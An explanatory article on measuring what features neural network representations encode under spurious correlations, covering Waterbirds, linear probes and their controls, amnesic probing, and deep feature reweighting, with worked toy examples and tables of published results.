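# Measuring the richness and redundancy of features in learned representations

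## What a network keeps after training on a misleading correlation

A spurious correlation is an association, in a model's training data, between a label and a property of the input that does not determine the label. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a classifier that has learned to answer "cow" whenever an image contains grass will do well on most of them but fail on a cow on a beach. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a more serious case, in which networks detected pneumonia in chest X-rays by relying on metal tokens that differed between hospitals. Researchers also study the problem under the names shortcut learning, dataset bias and group robustness.

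When such a classifier fails, the network may not encode the information it should have used, or it may encode that information but give it little influence on the answer. Telling these cases apart requires measuring what the network encodes.

### Waterbirds

Much of the evidence comes from one artificial dataset, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Each image shows a bird cut out of a photograph and pasted onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The label is either waterbird (gulls, pelicans, mallards and similar species) or landbird (every other species). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

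A feature is a property of the input, such as the shape of the bird or the scenery behind it. The bird is the core feature, because it determines the label wherever the picture comes from. The background is the spurious feature. Each combination of label and spurious feature forms a group, and the four groups differ greatly in size. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) count 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

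Standard training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the network to minimize the average loss over all training images, where the loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Every image counts equally, so the 240 images with a mismatched background carry 5% of the weight. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the training images right but every image in two of the four groups wrong.

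Average accuracy can hide poor performance on rare groups, so researchers compute the accuracy within each group and report the lowest, called worst-group accuracy. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, ERM reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The same network had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but the way it fitted those rare images did not carry over to new ones.

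The 60.0% depends on how the network was trained, so a baseline quoted without its training recipe means little. In the same study, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights, and it was 6.7% after a single pass through the data. Roder and Schweighofer got 74.9% from the same type of network. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports a range from 20% to 84% for ERM across four pretrained networks and two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA is a set of celebrity faces in which hair colour is the label and gender is the spurious feature.

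Better pretraining has not closed the gap on its own. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) started from CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and captions, and standard training gave 87.5% average accuracy and 73.9% on the worst group. Roder and Schweighofer also tested general-purpose models without training them on Waterbirds. CLIP scored 31.5% on its worst group, and the vision-language model Qwen3-VL scored 70.6%, even when prompted to ignore the background. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that Waterbirds contains wrong labels, which account for some of the errors.

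A classifier of this kind has two parts, a backbone and a head. The backbone makes up nearly all of the network and turns an image into a list of numbers called the representation. In ResNet-50, the image network most of these studies use, the list has 2,048 entries. The head is a final linear layer that multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and predicts a label from the sum.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds correctly classified 73.8% of its worst group on ordinary test images, and 93.7% when the background was replaced with plain grey. The network's representation still encoded the bird, even though misleading backgrounds caused classification errors.

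That observation started a debate about whether the backbone or the head is at fault. If the backbone already provides the features the task needs, retraining only the head on data with equal-sized groups should repair the classifier. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is based on this idea. Hill and colleagues stress that any such repair depends on ERM having learned both the core and the spurious feature.

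### Present, strong, used

Papers on this subject often call a representation "rich", "diverse" or "redundant". These words conflate three questions that can have different answers for the same feature in the same network.

A feature is present if a simple classifier, trained on the frozen representation, can recover it for inputs the classifier has not seen. The classifier's accuracy on those inputs is the feature's decodability.

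A feature's strength is how far it moves the representation. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) measure strength as the share of the representation's total variance that can be predicted from the feature's value alone. They trained a small network on strings of 32 binary inputs to output an easy feature, the value of a single input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network got both right every time on held-out data, but the easy feature took up far more of the variance in the last layer before the output. A plot of the two directions with the most variation showed two clusters, separated entirely by the easy feature. Someone looking only at that plot would conclude that the network had never learned the hard one.

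A classifier uses a feature if changing that feature, and nothing else, would change its prediction. Decodability can be a badly misleading guide to whether a feature is used. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every main verb in the training data was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained a second classifier to predict tense from the frozen sentence representations of their simplest network. It was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% when the network had been trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. In a related test, accuracy fell to about 60% when the word vectors started out random. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability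 research, makes the general point that a representation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

"Redundant" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the same information is readable from many separate subsets of neurons (copied redundancy), or that several different features would each suffice to predict the training label (predictive redundancy). Only predictive redundancy offers a fallback when a correlation breaks, because if the background stops predicting the label, every copy of the background feature fails with it.

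The measures in common use divide up as follows.

| Family of measures | What it computes | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | How accurately a linear classifier recovers an attribute from the frozen representation | Present |
| DFR, used as a measure | Worst-group accuracy after retraining the head on balanced groups | Present, for the core feature |
| Concept counts | How many labelled concepts the representation separates above a fixed threshold | Present, for many concepts at once |
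| Tests on subsets of neurons | Whether a part of the representation does the work of the whole | Present, and in how many copies |
| Variance explained | The share of total variance that follows from one feature | Strong |
| Effective rank and other summaries of the spectrum | How evenly variation spreads over directions | Strong, without naming the features |
| Similarity indices such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) | How similarly two representations arrange the same inputs | Mostly strong, since high-variance features dominate the score |
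| Interventions on the input | Whether the prediction changes when, say, only the background changes | Used |

Most of the table concerns presence and strength. Claims about robustness concern use.

### A representation with two coordinates

A toy example shows the difference exactly. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, code the label and the spurious attribute as +1 or −1 and draw data with a core axis and a spurious axis. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, use a version that stretches the spurious axis by a factor of 5. The example here is the stretched version without the noise that both studies add. Its representation has two coordinates. The core coordinate c is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the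 spurious coordinate s is +5 for a water background and −5 for a land background. In the evaluation data, the four groups (combinations of bird and background) are equally common, so c and s are independent.

The last two columns of the next table give the output of two possible heads. A positive sum means "waterbird".

| Image | c | s | Head A: c + s | Head B: 6c + s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +1 | +5 | +6 | +11 |
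| Waterbird on land | +1 | −5 | −4 | +1 |
| Landbird on water | −1 | +5 | +4 | −1 |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −5 | −6 | −11 |

Head A gives both coordinates the same weight, so its prediction always follows the background coordinate, which is five times larger. It misclassifies every example in two of the groups, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Head B weights the core coordinate more than five times as heavily as the background coordinate and classifies every example correctly. Both heads use the same representation, so a metric computed from the representation alone can't distinguish them. Such a metric can still predict robustness in practice, but only if training tends to produce one kind of head more often than the other. Training does tend to produce heads like A, because a large coordinate can separate most of the training data with small weights.

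Several of the measures rest on variance, covariance and singular values, and the example is small enough to work these out by hand.

A coordinate's variance is the average squared distance of its values from their average. Both coordinates average 0. The core coordinate always lies at distance 1, so its variance is 1. The spurious coordinate always lies at distance 5, so its variance is 25. The background therefore accounts for 96% of the total variance of 26. The bird accounts for only 4%, but it can still be decoded perfectly.

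Covariance describes whether two coordinates move together. It is the average product of their signed distances from their means. The four rows of the table give products of +5, −5, −5 and +5, so the covariance is 0, as it must be for independent coordinates. If the background matches the bird in 95% of the training data and the two types of bird are equally common, the covariance is 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 5 = 4.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.9.

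The covariance matrix has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances off it. Its eigenvalues are the variances along perpendicular directions chosen so that the data have no covariance between them. In the evaluation data, those directions are the two axes, and the eigenvalues are 25 and 1. In the training data, the main direction tilts from the background axis toward the bird axis, and the eigenvalues become about 25.8 and 0.2. The backbone is the same in both cases, but a summary of its spectrum depends on the images used, and correlated images make its variance look more concentrated in one direction.

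Singular values carry nearly the same information on a different scale. If the representations of n images are the rows of a matrix, with the average of each column subtracted, then squaring a singular value of this matrix and dividing by n gives an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. (Holstege and colleagues, among others, divide by n − 1, which hardly matters for large n.) For the four images in the table, the singular values are 10 and 2, which give variances of 100/4 = 25 and 4/4 = 1. The background's singular value is therefore 5 times the other, while its variance is 25 times the other, so a measure built on singular values will make the same representation look more balanced than one built on variances.

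### Three kinds of shift

A claim that a model is robust also needs to specify what kind of change it is robust to. Data can change between training and use in several ways, and a measure that predicts how well a model handles one change may not predict how well it handles another.

Spurious correlations stop holding when group proportions change. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats the training data as a mixture of groups, where group g has share α_g. In deployment the shares change to β_g, but the distribution of images within each group stays the same. In Waterbirds, for example, the training shares range from 1.2% to 73.0%, while the test set splits each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. If A_g is the accuracy within group g, overall accuracy in deployment is the sum of β_g × A_g. This sum is never lower than the smallest A_g, so worst-group accuracy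 is a lower bound on overall accuracy for any group shares. The shift is hardest when some groups have a training share of zero. When Roder and Schweighofer removed all 240 mismatched images from the Waterbirds training set, ERM's worst-group accuracy dropped from 74.9% to 33.4%.

A classifier's accuracy can also fall without a misleading background, when noise, blur or a change of brightness degrades the images but the labels stay the same. *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fell from 95.3% on clean images to 76.4% on heavily corrupted ones.

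Classes that were absent from the original training change the task, so the usual test discards the old head, freezes the backbone and trains a new linear classifier on those classes. The result depends on whether the backbone encodes features that the new classes need, regardless of which features the old head used.

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, trained many networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the geometry of the cloud of representations that each class forms. Networks with higher-dimensional clouds did better on new classes, even among networks with nearly the same ordinary test accuracy. On corrupted images, that relationship disappeared and ordinary test accuracy best predicted performance. Chou and colleagues interpret low-dimensional clouds as a sign that a network relies on few features, possibly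 shortcuts, but neither test changes how often a background appears with a label.

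## Testing for many attributes with linear probes

A linear probe tests for one attribute. To describe a representation more fully, researchers fit one probe for each attribute they have labels for and treat the accuracies as a profile of what the network encodes.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the backbone, run every image through it once and store the representations.
2. Collect labels for each attribute. For Waterbirds these might be the type of bird, the background, the bird's size and the brightness of the picture.
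3. Choose or resample the images so that the attributes are uncorrelated, and split them into training, validation and test sets.
4. For each attribute, fit a linear classifier. If the attribute is binary, with labels y = +1 or −1, the classifier predicts the sign of w·h + b, where h is the representation. Fitting minimizes the average of log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + b))) plus a penalty λ‖w‖², which keeps the weights small. The validation images determine λ.
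5. Measure each classifier's accuracy on the test images, and record the accuracy of guessing next to it.

The held-out images are essential because a linear classifier can separate almost any small set of examples when the representation has thousands of entries. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted probes for 148 kinds of object to ResNet-50 activations, using 50 images with each object and 50 without it. Every probe classified its training images perfectly, but average accuracy on new images was 81%.

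The penalty matters too, since it favours features that change the representation a lot, so researchers search over settings. The supplementary material for *What shapes feature representations?* describes trying six learning rates and six penalty strengths for each probe and keeping the best of the 36 combinations on validation data.

On the two-coordinate representation from the previous section, the probes would reach 100% accuracy for both the bird and the background. Papers often take such a result as proof that the network learned both attributes. This conclusion requires that each probe read the attribute itself rather than something correlated with it, that the accuracy come from the representation rather than the probe's ability to memorize, and that training put the information there. If "learned" means that the network relies on the attribute, its predictions must also depend on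 it.

### Correlated attributes

Suppose a backbone discarded the bird and kept only the background coordinate. A bird probe fitted to images in which 95% of the backgrounds match the bird would score 95% on held-out images from the same source, but 50% on images with independent attributes. Similarly, a "shape" probe can score well by using colour if most of the triangles are red.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a probe to detect, say, horses, and collected images without a horse that the probe wrongly flagged. They then trained a second probe to separate these false alarms from other horse-free images. Although their training images never included the target object, probes built this way detected it with 74% average accuracy, against 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. Some false alarms probably share real parts with the target, as a cow does with a horse, so background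 scenery may not explain all of the 74%. Even so, the 81% is weak evidence that ordinary probes detect the objects themselves.

The problem is severe in face datasets. According to *MANCE* (2026), the correlation between the attributes "male" and "wearing lipstick" has a magnitude of about 0.78 across CelebA. If each attribute were present in half the images, either one would correctly predict the other in 89% of them, so a network that encoded only gender would appear to encode lipstick as well. In *ICON decomposition* (2026), Rane, Simnacher and colleagues measured the effect in simulated images where they knew which attributes influenced the network. When they raised an irrelevant attribute's correlation with an influential one from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes gave to the irrelevant attribute grew 8- to 12-fold.

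Milder correlations can be harmless if the attribute is easy to read. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and correlated pairs of these attributes to varying degrees. Probes performed well up to a correlation of about 0.5 and got worse beyond it. But the language models they used encoded all four attributes well. If an attribute is weakly encoded or missing, a probe for it can rely only on the correlated attribute.

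Balancing the data removes only the correlations that someone has labelled. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that a probe that distinguished human from AI-written text responded mostly to punctuation. In that dataset, AI text usually ended in a full stop, while human text more often ended in a space.

### The probe's own ability to learn

A flexible probe with enough examples can learn a task that the representation does little to support. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed checking for this with a control task. They probed ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in its context, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so the probe had to memorize which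 tag went with each word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform about equally well on the real task, but the largest could have got most of its accuracy by memorizing a word list. The control shows that its 97.3% accuracy need not reflect grammatical structure in the representation. The linear probe's 71.2% accuracy on random tags suggests that linear probes can have this problem too.

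Selectivity can be misleading because a high score on random tags can come from the representation as well as from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the representation doesn't help a probe learn random tags. This criticism seems right, because a representation that identifies each word clearly makes any word-to-tag table easier to learn.

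Images have no counterpart to a repeated word, so vision studies usually shuffle the labels. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probed 14 frozen image encoders and compared each score with the 95th percentile of scores from 1,000 runs on shuffled labels. On one colour task, the scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.62 and the thresholds were 0.58 and 0.59, so even the highest score exceeded its threshold by at most 0.04.

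A full shuffle also destroys the correlations that a probe might exploit, so it can't detect shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states succeed when patched into a language model, and success depends partly on a state's position in the chain of reasoning. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, so a probe that uses only position does equally well on real and shuffled labels. The actual probes did better on the real labels. Similarly, if a shape probe might be relying on colour, one could shuffle the shape labels only among images of the same colour.

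Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels uncompressed, which takes t₁ log₂ K bits for K possible labels. Both sides train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe assigned probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Both sides then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until all the labels are sent. The total number of bits is the description length.

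Suppose a probe predicts 100 binary labels from each of two representations. With the first, it assigns probability 0.9 to the correct label after 10 examples, while with the second it guesses until it has seen 50. Each guess takes 1 bit and each later prediction takes −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits, so the totals are 10 + 90 × 0.15 ≈ 24 bits and 50 + 50 × 0.15 ≈ 58 bits. Final accuracy would be the same for both, but the difference in description length shows that the features are not equally accessible.

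Voita and Titov found that a probe on ELMo's lowest layer was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on parts of speech (93.7%). But its description length still differed clearly between the two, at 302 kilobits for random tags and 173 for parts of speech.

### What training added

Even a network with random weights preserves a lot of information about its input. Without an untrained network for comparison, researchers can easily credit training with features that were there before it began.

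In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) built Trifeature, an image dataset in which they controlled every attribute. It combines ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, with 100 versions of each combination, for 100,000 images in all. For each experiment, they trained an image network, either AlexNet or the newer ResNet-50, to classify one attribute. They used seven of the attribute's ten values, so guessing would give 14.3% accuracy. They then fitted probes for all three attributes on images where the attributes were independent.

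Linear probes decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. They were less accurate for shape and least accurate for texture, though above chance for all three. On a different dataset, of large letters made up of small ones, probes on the same layer identified the large and small letters each more than 60% of the time, where chance was 4.3%. Accuracy for an untrained ResNet-50 was about 25%. An accuracy of 50% after training would therefore be a decrease for AlexNet but an increase for ResNet-50.

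Training enhanced the target attribute, making it more decodable than before training unless it was already perfectly decodable. Training also partly suppressed the other attributes, which became less decodable but could still be decoded above chance.

Hermann and Lampinen then made two attributes each predict the label perfectly. This predictive redundancy in the training data didn't guarantee redundancy in the representation. A network could have kept both attributes, but one was always much more decodable than the other. Colour was more decodable than shape, and shape more than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. In some layers of AlexNet, the less decodable attribute became harder to decode than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

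When one attribute was perfectly predictive and another only partly so, training generally preserved or suppressed the partly predictive one. The strength of the correlation between them made little difference until they matched in 90% of images, when the partly predictive attribute became slightly more decodable than in the untrained network.

The network also didn't always rely on the more reliable feature. In a further experiment, each input was a string of 32 binary values. A hard feature, which required comparing two of these values, matched the label 90% of the time, while the reliability of an easy feature, which a linear layer could extract, was varied. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time. Probes could recover the hard feature reliably only when the network used it, and larger, nonlinear probes did little better.

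It is less clear how far these results extend to photographs. The NeurIPS (2020) meta-review of *What shapes feature representations?* lists two concerns that the paper left open: whether the findings carry over to real-world data such as ImageNet, and the lack of control over how difficult each attribute was. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) later found, in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, that core features were highly decodable after ERM on several natural datasets. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found that networks kept spurious features in the representation after fully learning the core feature.

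Most networks in this literature start from pretrained weights, so the baseline needs both an untrained network and the pretrained backbone before fine-tuning. Comparing against the backbone shows what the new task added. Even if probe accuracy rises during training, that doesn't prove the task needed the attribute. In synthetic tests by Ravichander and colleagues, probes decoded properties well above chance even though those properties were random noise with respect to the task.

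### Removing a feature

None of these controls shows that the network uses an attribute. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests this by deleting the attribute from the representation and checking whether predictions change. If a probe's direction is a unit vector w, replacing the representation h with h − (w·h)w removes its component along w. Elazar and colleagues fitted a probe, removed its directions, fitted another to what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always predicting the most common label.

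In the two-coordinate example, this test distinguishes two heads that a probe can't tell apart. Deleting the bird coordinate leaves the predictions of head A (c + s) unchanged but lowers the accuracy of head B (6c + s) from 100% to 50%.

Deleting many directions can damage a representation whatever they encode, so the method needs a control that deletes the same number of random directions. Elazar and colleagues ran both the method and the control on BERT, a language model, and measured how often it still identified the right word. BERT was right about 94% of the time with nothing removed.

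| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The start of a phrase was easy to decode, but removing this information did not harm BERT's word predictions. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage done by removal. However, the result depends on whether BERT's input includes the word being predicted, as it did in these tests. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing phrase-start information lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions.

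*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests and found that the original removal method removed too much. For grammatical relations, it needed 779 projections and left word accuracy at 8.7%. The same number of random projections left it at 4.7%, so the drop was not evidence that the model uses grammatical relations. A method that removes one direction per class, computed from the class averages, needed only 41 directions. Accuracy fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% when random directions were removed, which is much better evidence that the model uses this information.

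Correlated attributes are a problem here too, because removing gender from a face representation would also remove much of the information about lipstick. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the true labels back to the model and retraining its later layers. Accuracy recovered completely for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, which suggests that the procedure had also removed other information.

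### When a probe fails

A failed probe doesn't prove that the feature is absent. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether frozen image models encode which colour goes with which shape in a cluttered scene. These models produce a vector for each patch of the image, and the usual probe reads one summary of these vectors, such as their average. Such probes scored at most 3.5%, close to the chance level of 2.8%. A probe that learned which patches to attend to before combining their vectors scored 93.5% on the same frozen model.

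The meaning of the failure depends on whether the question is about the classification head or the whole backbone. ResNet-50's own head takes an average over the image as input, so neither it nor any replacement with the same input can use information that averaging destroys. Showing that no part of the backbone encoded the feature would require probing the earlier layers.

### A battery of 113 tests

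Kantamneni and colleagues assembled one of the larger recent batteries, with 113 yes-or-no tasks for language models. The tasks include predicting whether a headline made the front page and whether a sentence is grammatical. For each task, they took the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model, at the last token of the text, and usually trained on up to 1,024 examples. They tried five kinds of classifier with ten settings each, chose the best on validation data, and then evaluated it on test data. Choosing by test score instead would inflate the profile, because the best of 50 test scores is partly luck.

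The main question was whether sparse autoencoders improve probing. A sparse autoencoder converts activations into a much longer list of units, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each unit stands for one recognizable concept. Probes on these units beat ordinary probes on only 2.2% of the datasets.

The battery also exposed problems with the labels and with generalization to new data. A vote among three language models differed from the labels on a quarter of 1,000 sentences from a standard grammar dataset. One autoencoder unit detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99 (the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one), but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the text was translated into French. A profile describes what is decodable on a particular set of inputs, and high scores on that set may not hold on other data.

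### Turning a profile into one score

Ranking representations by richness requires reducing each profile to a single number. Raw accuracies shouldn't be averaged directly, because guessing is right 50% of the time on an attribute with two equally common values but only 14.3% of the time on one with seven. A common way to put them on the same scale is (a − q)/(1 − q), where a is the probe's accuracy and q is the accuracy of guessing. The score is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. If q is instead the accuracy of a probe on the untrained network, the score is the share of the possible improvement that training achieved.

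The average still depends on which attributes are on the list. Suppose network P scores 1.0 on colour and 0.4 on shape, while network Q scores 0.6 and 0.9. Their averages are 0.70 and 0.75, so Q looks richer. If we add labels for two finer colour distinctions, and each network does as well on them as it did on colour, P's average rises to 0.85 and Q's falls to 0.675. P now looks richer, although neither network has changed.

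Real attribute lists have this kind of imbalance. In CelebA, the five attributes most correlated with "male" include lipstick, heavy makeup and the absence of a beard, so encoding gender well raises a representation's score on all five. Rare attributes also tend to be left out of the evaluation. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) uses a dataset with 620 labelled visual attributes but probes only 570, because the rest had fewer than 16 training or test examples. Concept counts, which count the attributes that score above a threshold, avoid averaging but still depend on which attributes are listed.

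Rane and colleagues partly address this problem by considering all the attributes together and dividing the representation's variance among them, with any shared part going to the attribute that contributes most. The shares and an unexplained remainder add up to one, so a near-duplicate attribute can't inflate the total. In a network that estimates age from brain scans, age accounted for about 77% of the variance in the prediction, and about 22% remained unexplained by age and the 30 other attributes on the list. The remainder is a sign that the list may be missing attributes, but it doesn't identify them, and it also includes attributes that the network encodes nonlinearly. The shares measure how strongly attributes are encoded, so a probe could still succeed on an attribute with a small share.

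Weighting all attributes equally is a poor choice for measuring robustness. A Waterbirds network could raise its average by encoding the type of forest, the colour of the water and the brightness of the sky, without getting better at classifying waterbirds on land. The core feature matters most for those images, and its entry can fall while the average rises.

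## Core features decoded after training on spurious correlations

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) measures how well the core feature can be decoded from a representation. It fits a linear probe on data where the spurious feature does not help predict the label, and the score is the probe's accuracy on its worst group. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed DFR in 2022 to repair biased classifiers. Izmailov and colleagues used it later that year to measure how well different backbones encode core features.

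### The DFR procedure

1. Train the whole network with ERM. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the head and freeze the backbone.
3. From held-out data with group labels, keep every example of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
4. Compute the representations h of these examples and rescale each coordinate to an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
5. Fit a new head as one would fit a linear probe, except that the penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, not of their squares.
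6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 ten times and average the ten heads.
7. Measure the averaged head's accuracy in each group of the test set and report the lowest.

Kirichenko and colleagues choose λ by fitting heads with different values on half of the held-out data and comparing their worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refit on all the held-out data.

The two-coordinate example shows why balanced groups matter. Suppose the new head outputs w_c·c + w_s·s. The label times the output is w_c + 5w_s when the background matches the bird and w_c − 5w_s when it doesn't, and each case covers half of the balanced data. Increasing w_s raises this value on one half and lowers it by the same amount on the other. Because the loss is convex, its average is lowest when the two values are equal, which means w_s = 0. The new head therefore ignores the background and gets every group right, while head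 A, on the same representation, scored 0% on its worst group. The gap between a network's original worst-group accuracy and its DFR score is thus a rough estimate of how much of the failure comes from the head.

The estimate is rough because the score also depends on how well the new head is fitted. The usual held-out set for Waterbirds has 133 images in each of its two smallest groups, so each head must learn 2,048 weights from only 532 images. The penalty in step 5 helps by setting many weights to zero. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. On CelebA, a single head reached 85%, and averaging three heads raised this to 88.6%. Holstege and colleagues further improved the Waterbirds score by whitening the representation before fitting the DFR head, but whitening made no significant difference on CelebA or a text dataset. The backbone is the same in all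 these comparisons, so a difference of a few points between two DFR scores may not reflect a difference in the representations.

### Decoding a feature that the classifier ignores

Kirichenko and colleagues ran their most extreme test on Dominoes, a set of images that each stack one picture above another. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half determines the label and shows one of two harder classes: a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The top half matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. They trained a ResNet-20, a small image classifier, from random weights, without pretraining.

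When the match was perfect, the network's predictions depended only on the top half, and its worst-group accuracy was 0%. Yet a new head fitted to balanced groups distinguished 7s from 9s with 99% worst-group accuracy.

As a baseline for this result, Kirichenko and colleagues measured how much a network encodes about the bottom half without being trained on it. They trained a network on the top halves only and then fitted a DFR head to the complete images.

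| Bottom half | DFR score after training on top halves only | After training on both halves, 100% match | After training on both halves, 95% or 99% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 92.5% | 99% | Near the optimum |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% | Similar to top halves only | Near the optimum |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | Similar to top halves only | Near the optimum |

The optimum here is the accuracy of a network trained and tested with the top half blacked out. When the two halves matched perfectly in training, only the result for digits gives evidence that the network learned the core feature. The score of about 92% for coats and dresses does not, because a network that had never seen clothes did equally well. Once 1% of the training images broke the pattern, the network learned the bottom half in all three versions.

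The results for cars and trucks suggest that complexity matters as well as correlation. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) varied the two separately in synthetic data built from Boolean functions, and found that the network learned the core feature more slowly when the spurious correlation was stronger or the spurious feature was simpler. So the core feature may be hard to decode simply because training stopped too early.

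In a second experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues used more levels of correlation. They coloured handwritten digits so that each of five classes usually had its own colour, and trained a small network from random weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy; guessing would score about 20%.

| Images with their class's usual colour | Original head | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 94.5% | Not measured |
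| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

The original head degrades at much weaker correlations than the representation does. At 95% correlation, the head has lost more than 50 points, but the DFR score is only 3 points below the accuracy of a network trained without any correlation. The representation gets clearly worse only when there are almost no exceptions to the correlation. This helps reconcile the result with Hermann and Lampinen, who found that networks suppressed one of two attributes when both predicted the label perfectly. Training may also not account for all of the remaining 77.3%, since the experiment has no untrained network for comparison.

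### ERM and group DRO after DFR

If ordinary training already encodes the core feature, methods designed for robustness may improve only the head. Izmailov and colleagues tested this with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced along with Waterbirds. Group DRO minimizes the largest value of L_g + C/√n_g over all groups, where L_g is the average loss in group g, n_g is the group's size and C is a constant that gives small groups extra weight. It needs a group label for every training example. Izmailov and colleagues stopped training when worst-group accuracy on validation data was highest.

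| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | ERM | ERM + DFR | Group DRO | Group DRO + DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 68.8 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 44.0 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| MultiNLI | Logical relation between two sentences | Negation words | 67.5 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| CivilComments | Whether a comment is toxic | Mentions of gender, race, religion and similar identities | 61.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 77.3 |
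| FMOW | Land use in a satellite image | Region of the world | 31.4 | 41.6 | 33.1 | 42.5 |
| CXR-14 | Collapsed lung in a chest X-ray | Chest drain | 68.8 | 71.6 | – | – |

The scores are worst-group accuracies in percent, except for CXR-14, where they are the lowest AUC for any group, multiplied by 100. CXR-14 has no group labels for its training images, so group DRO can't run on it.

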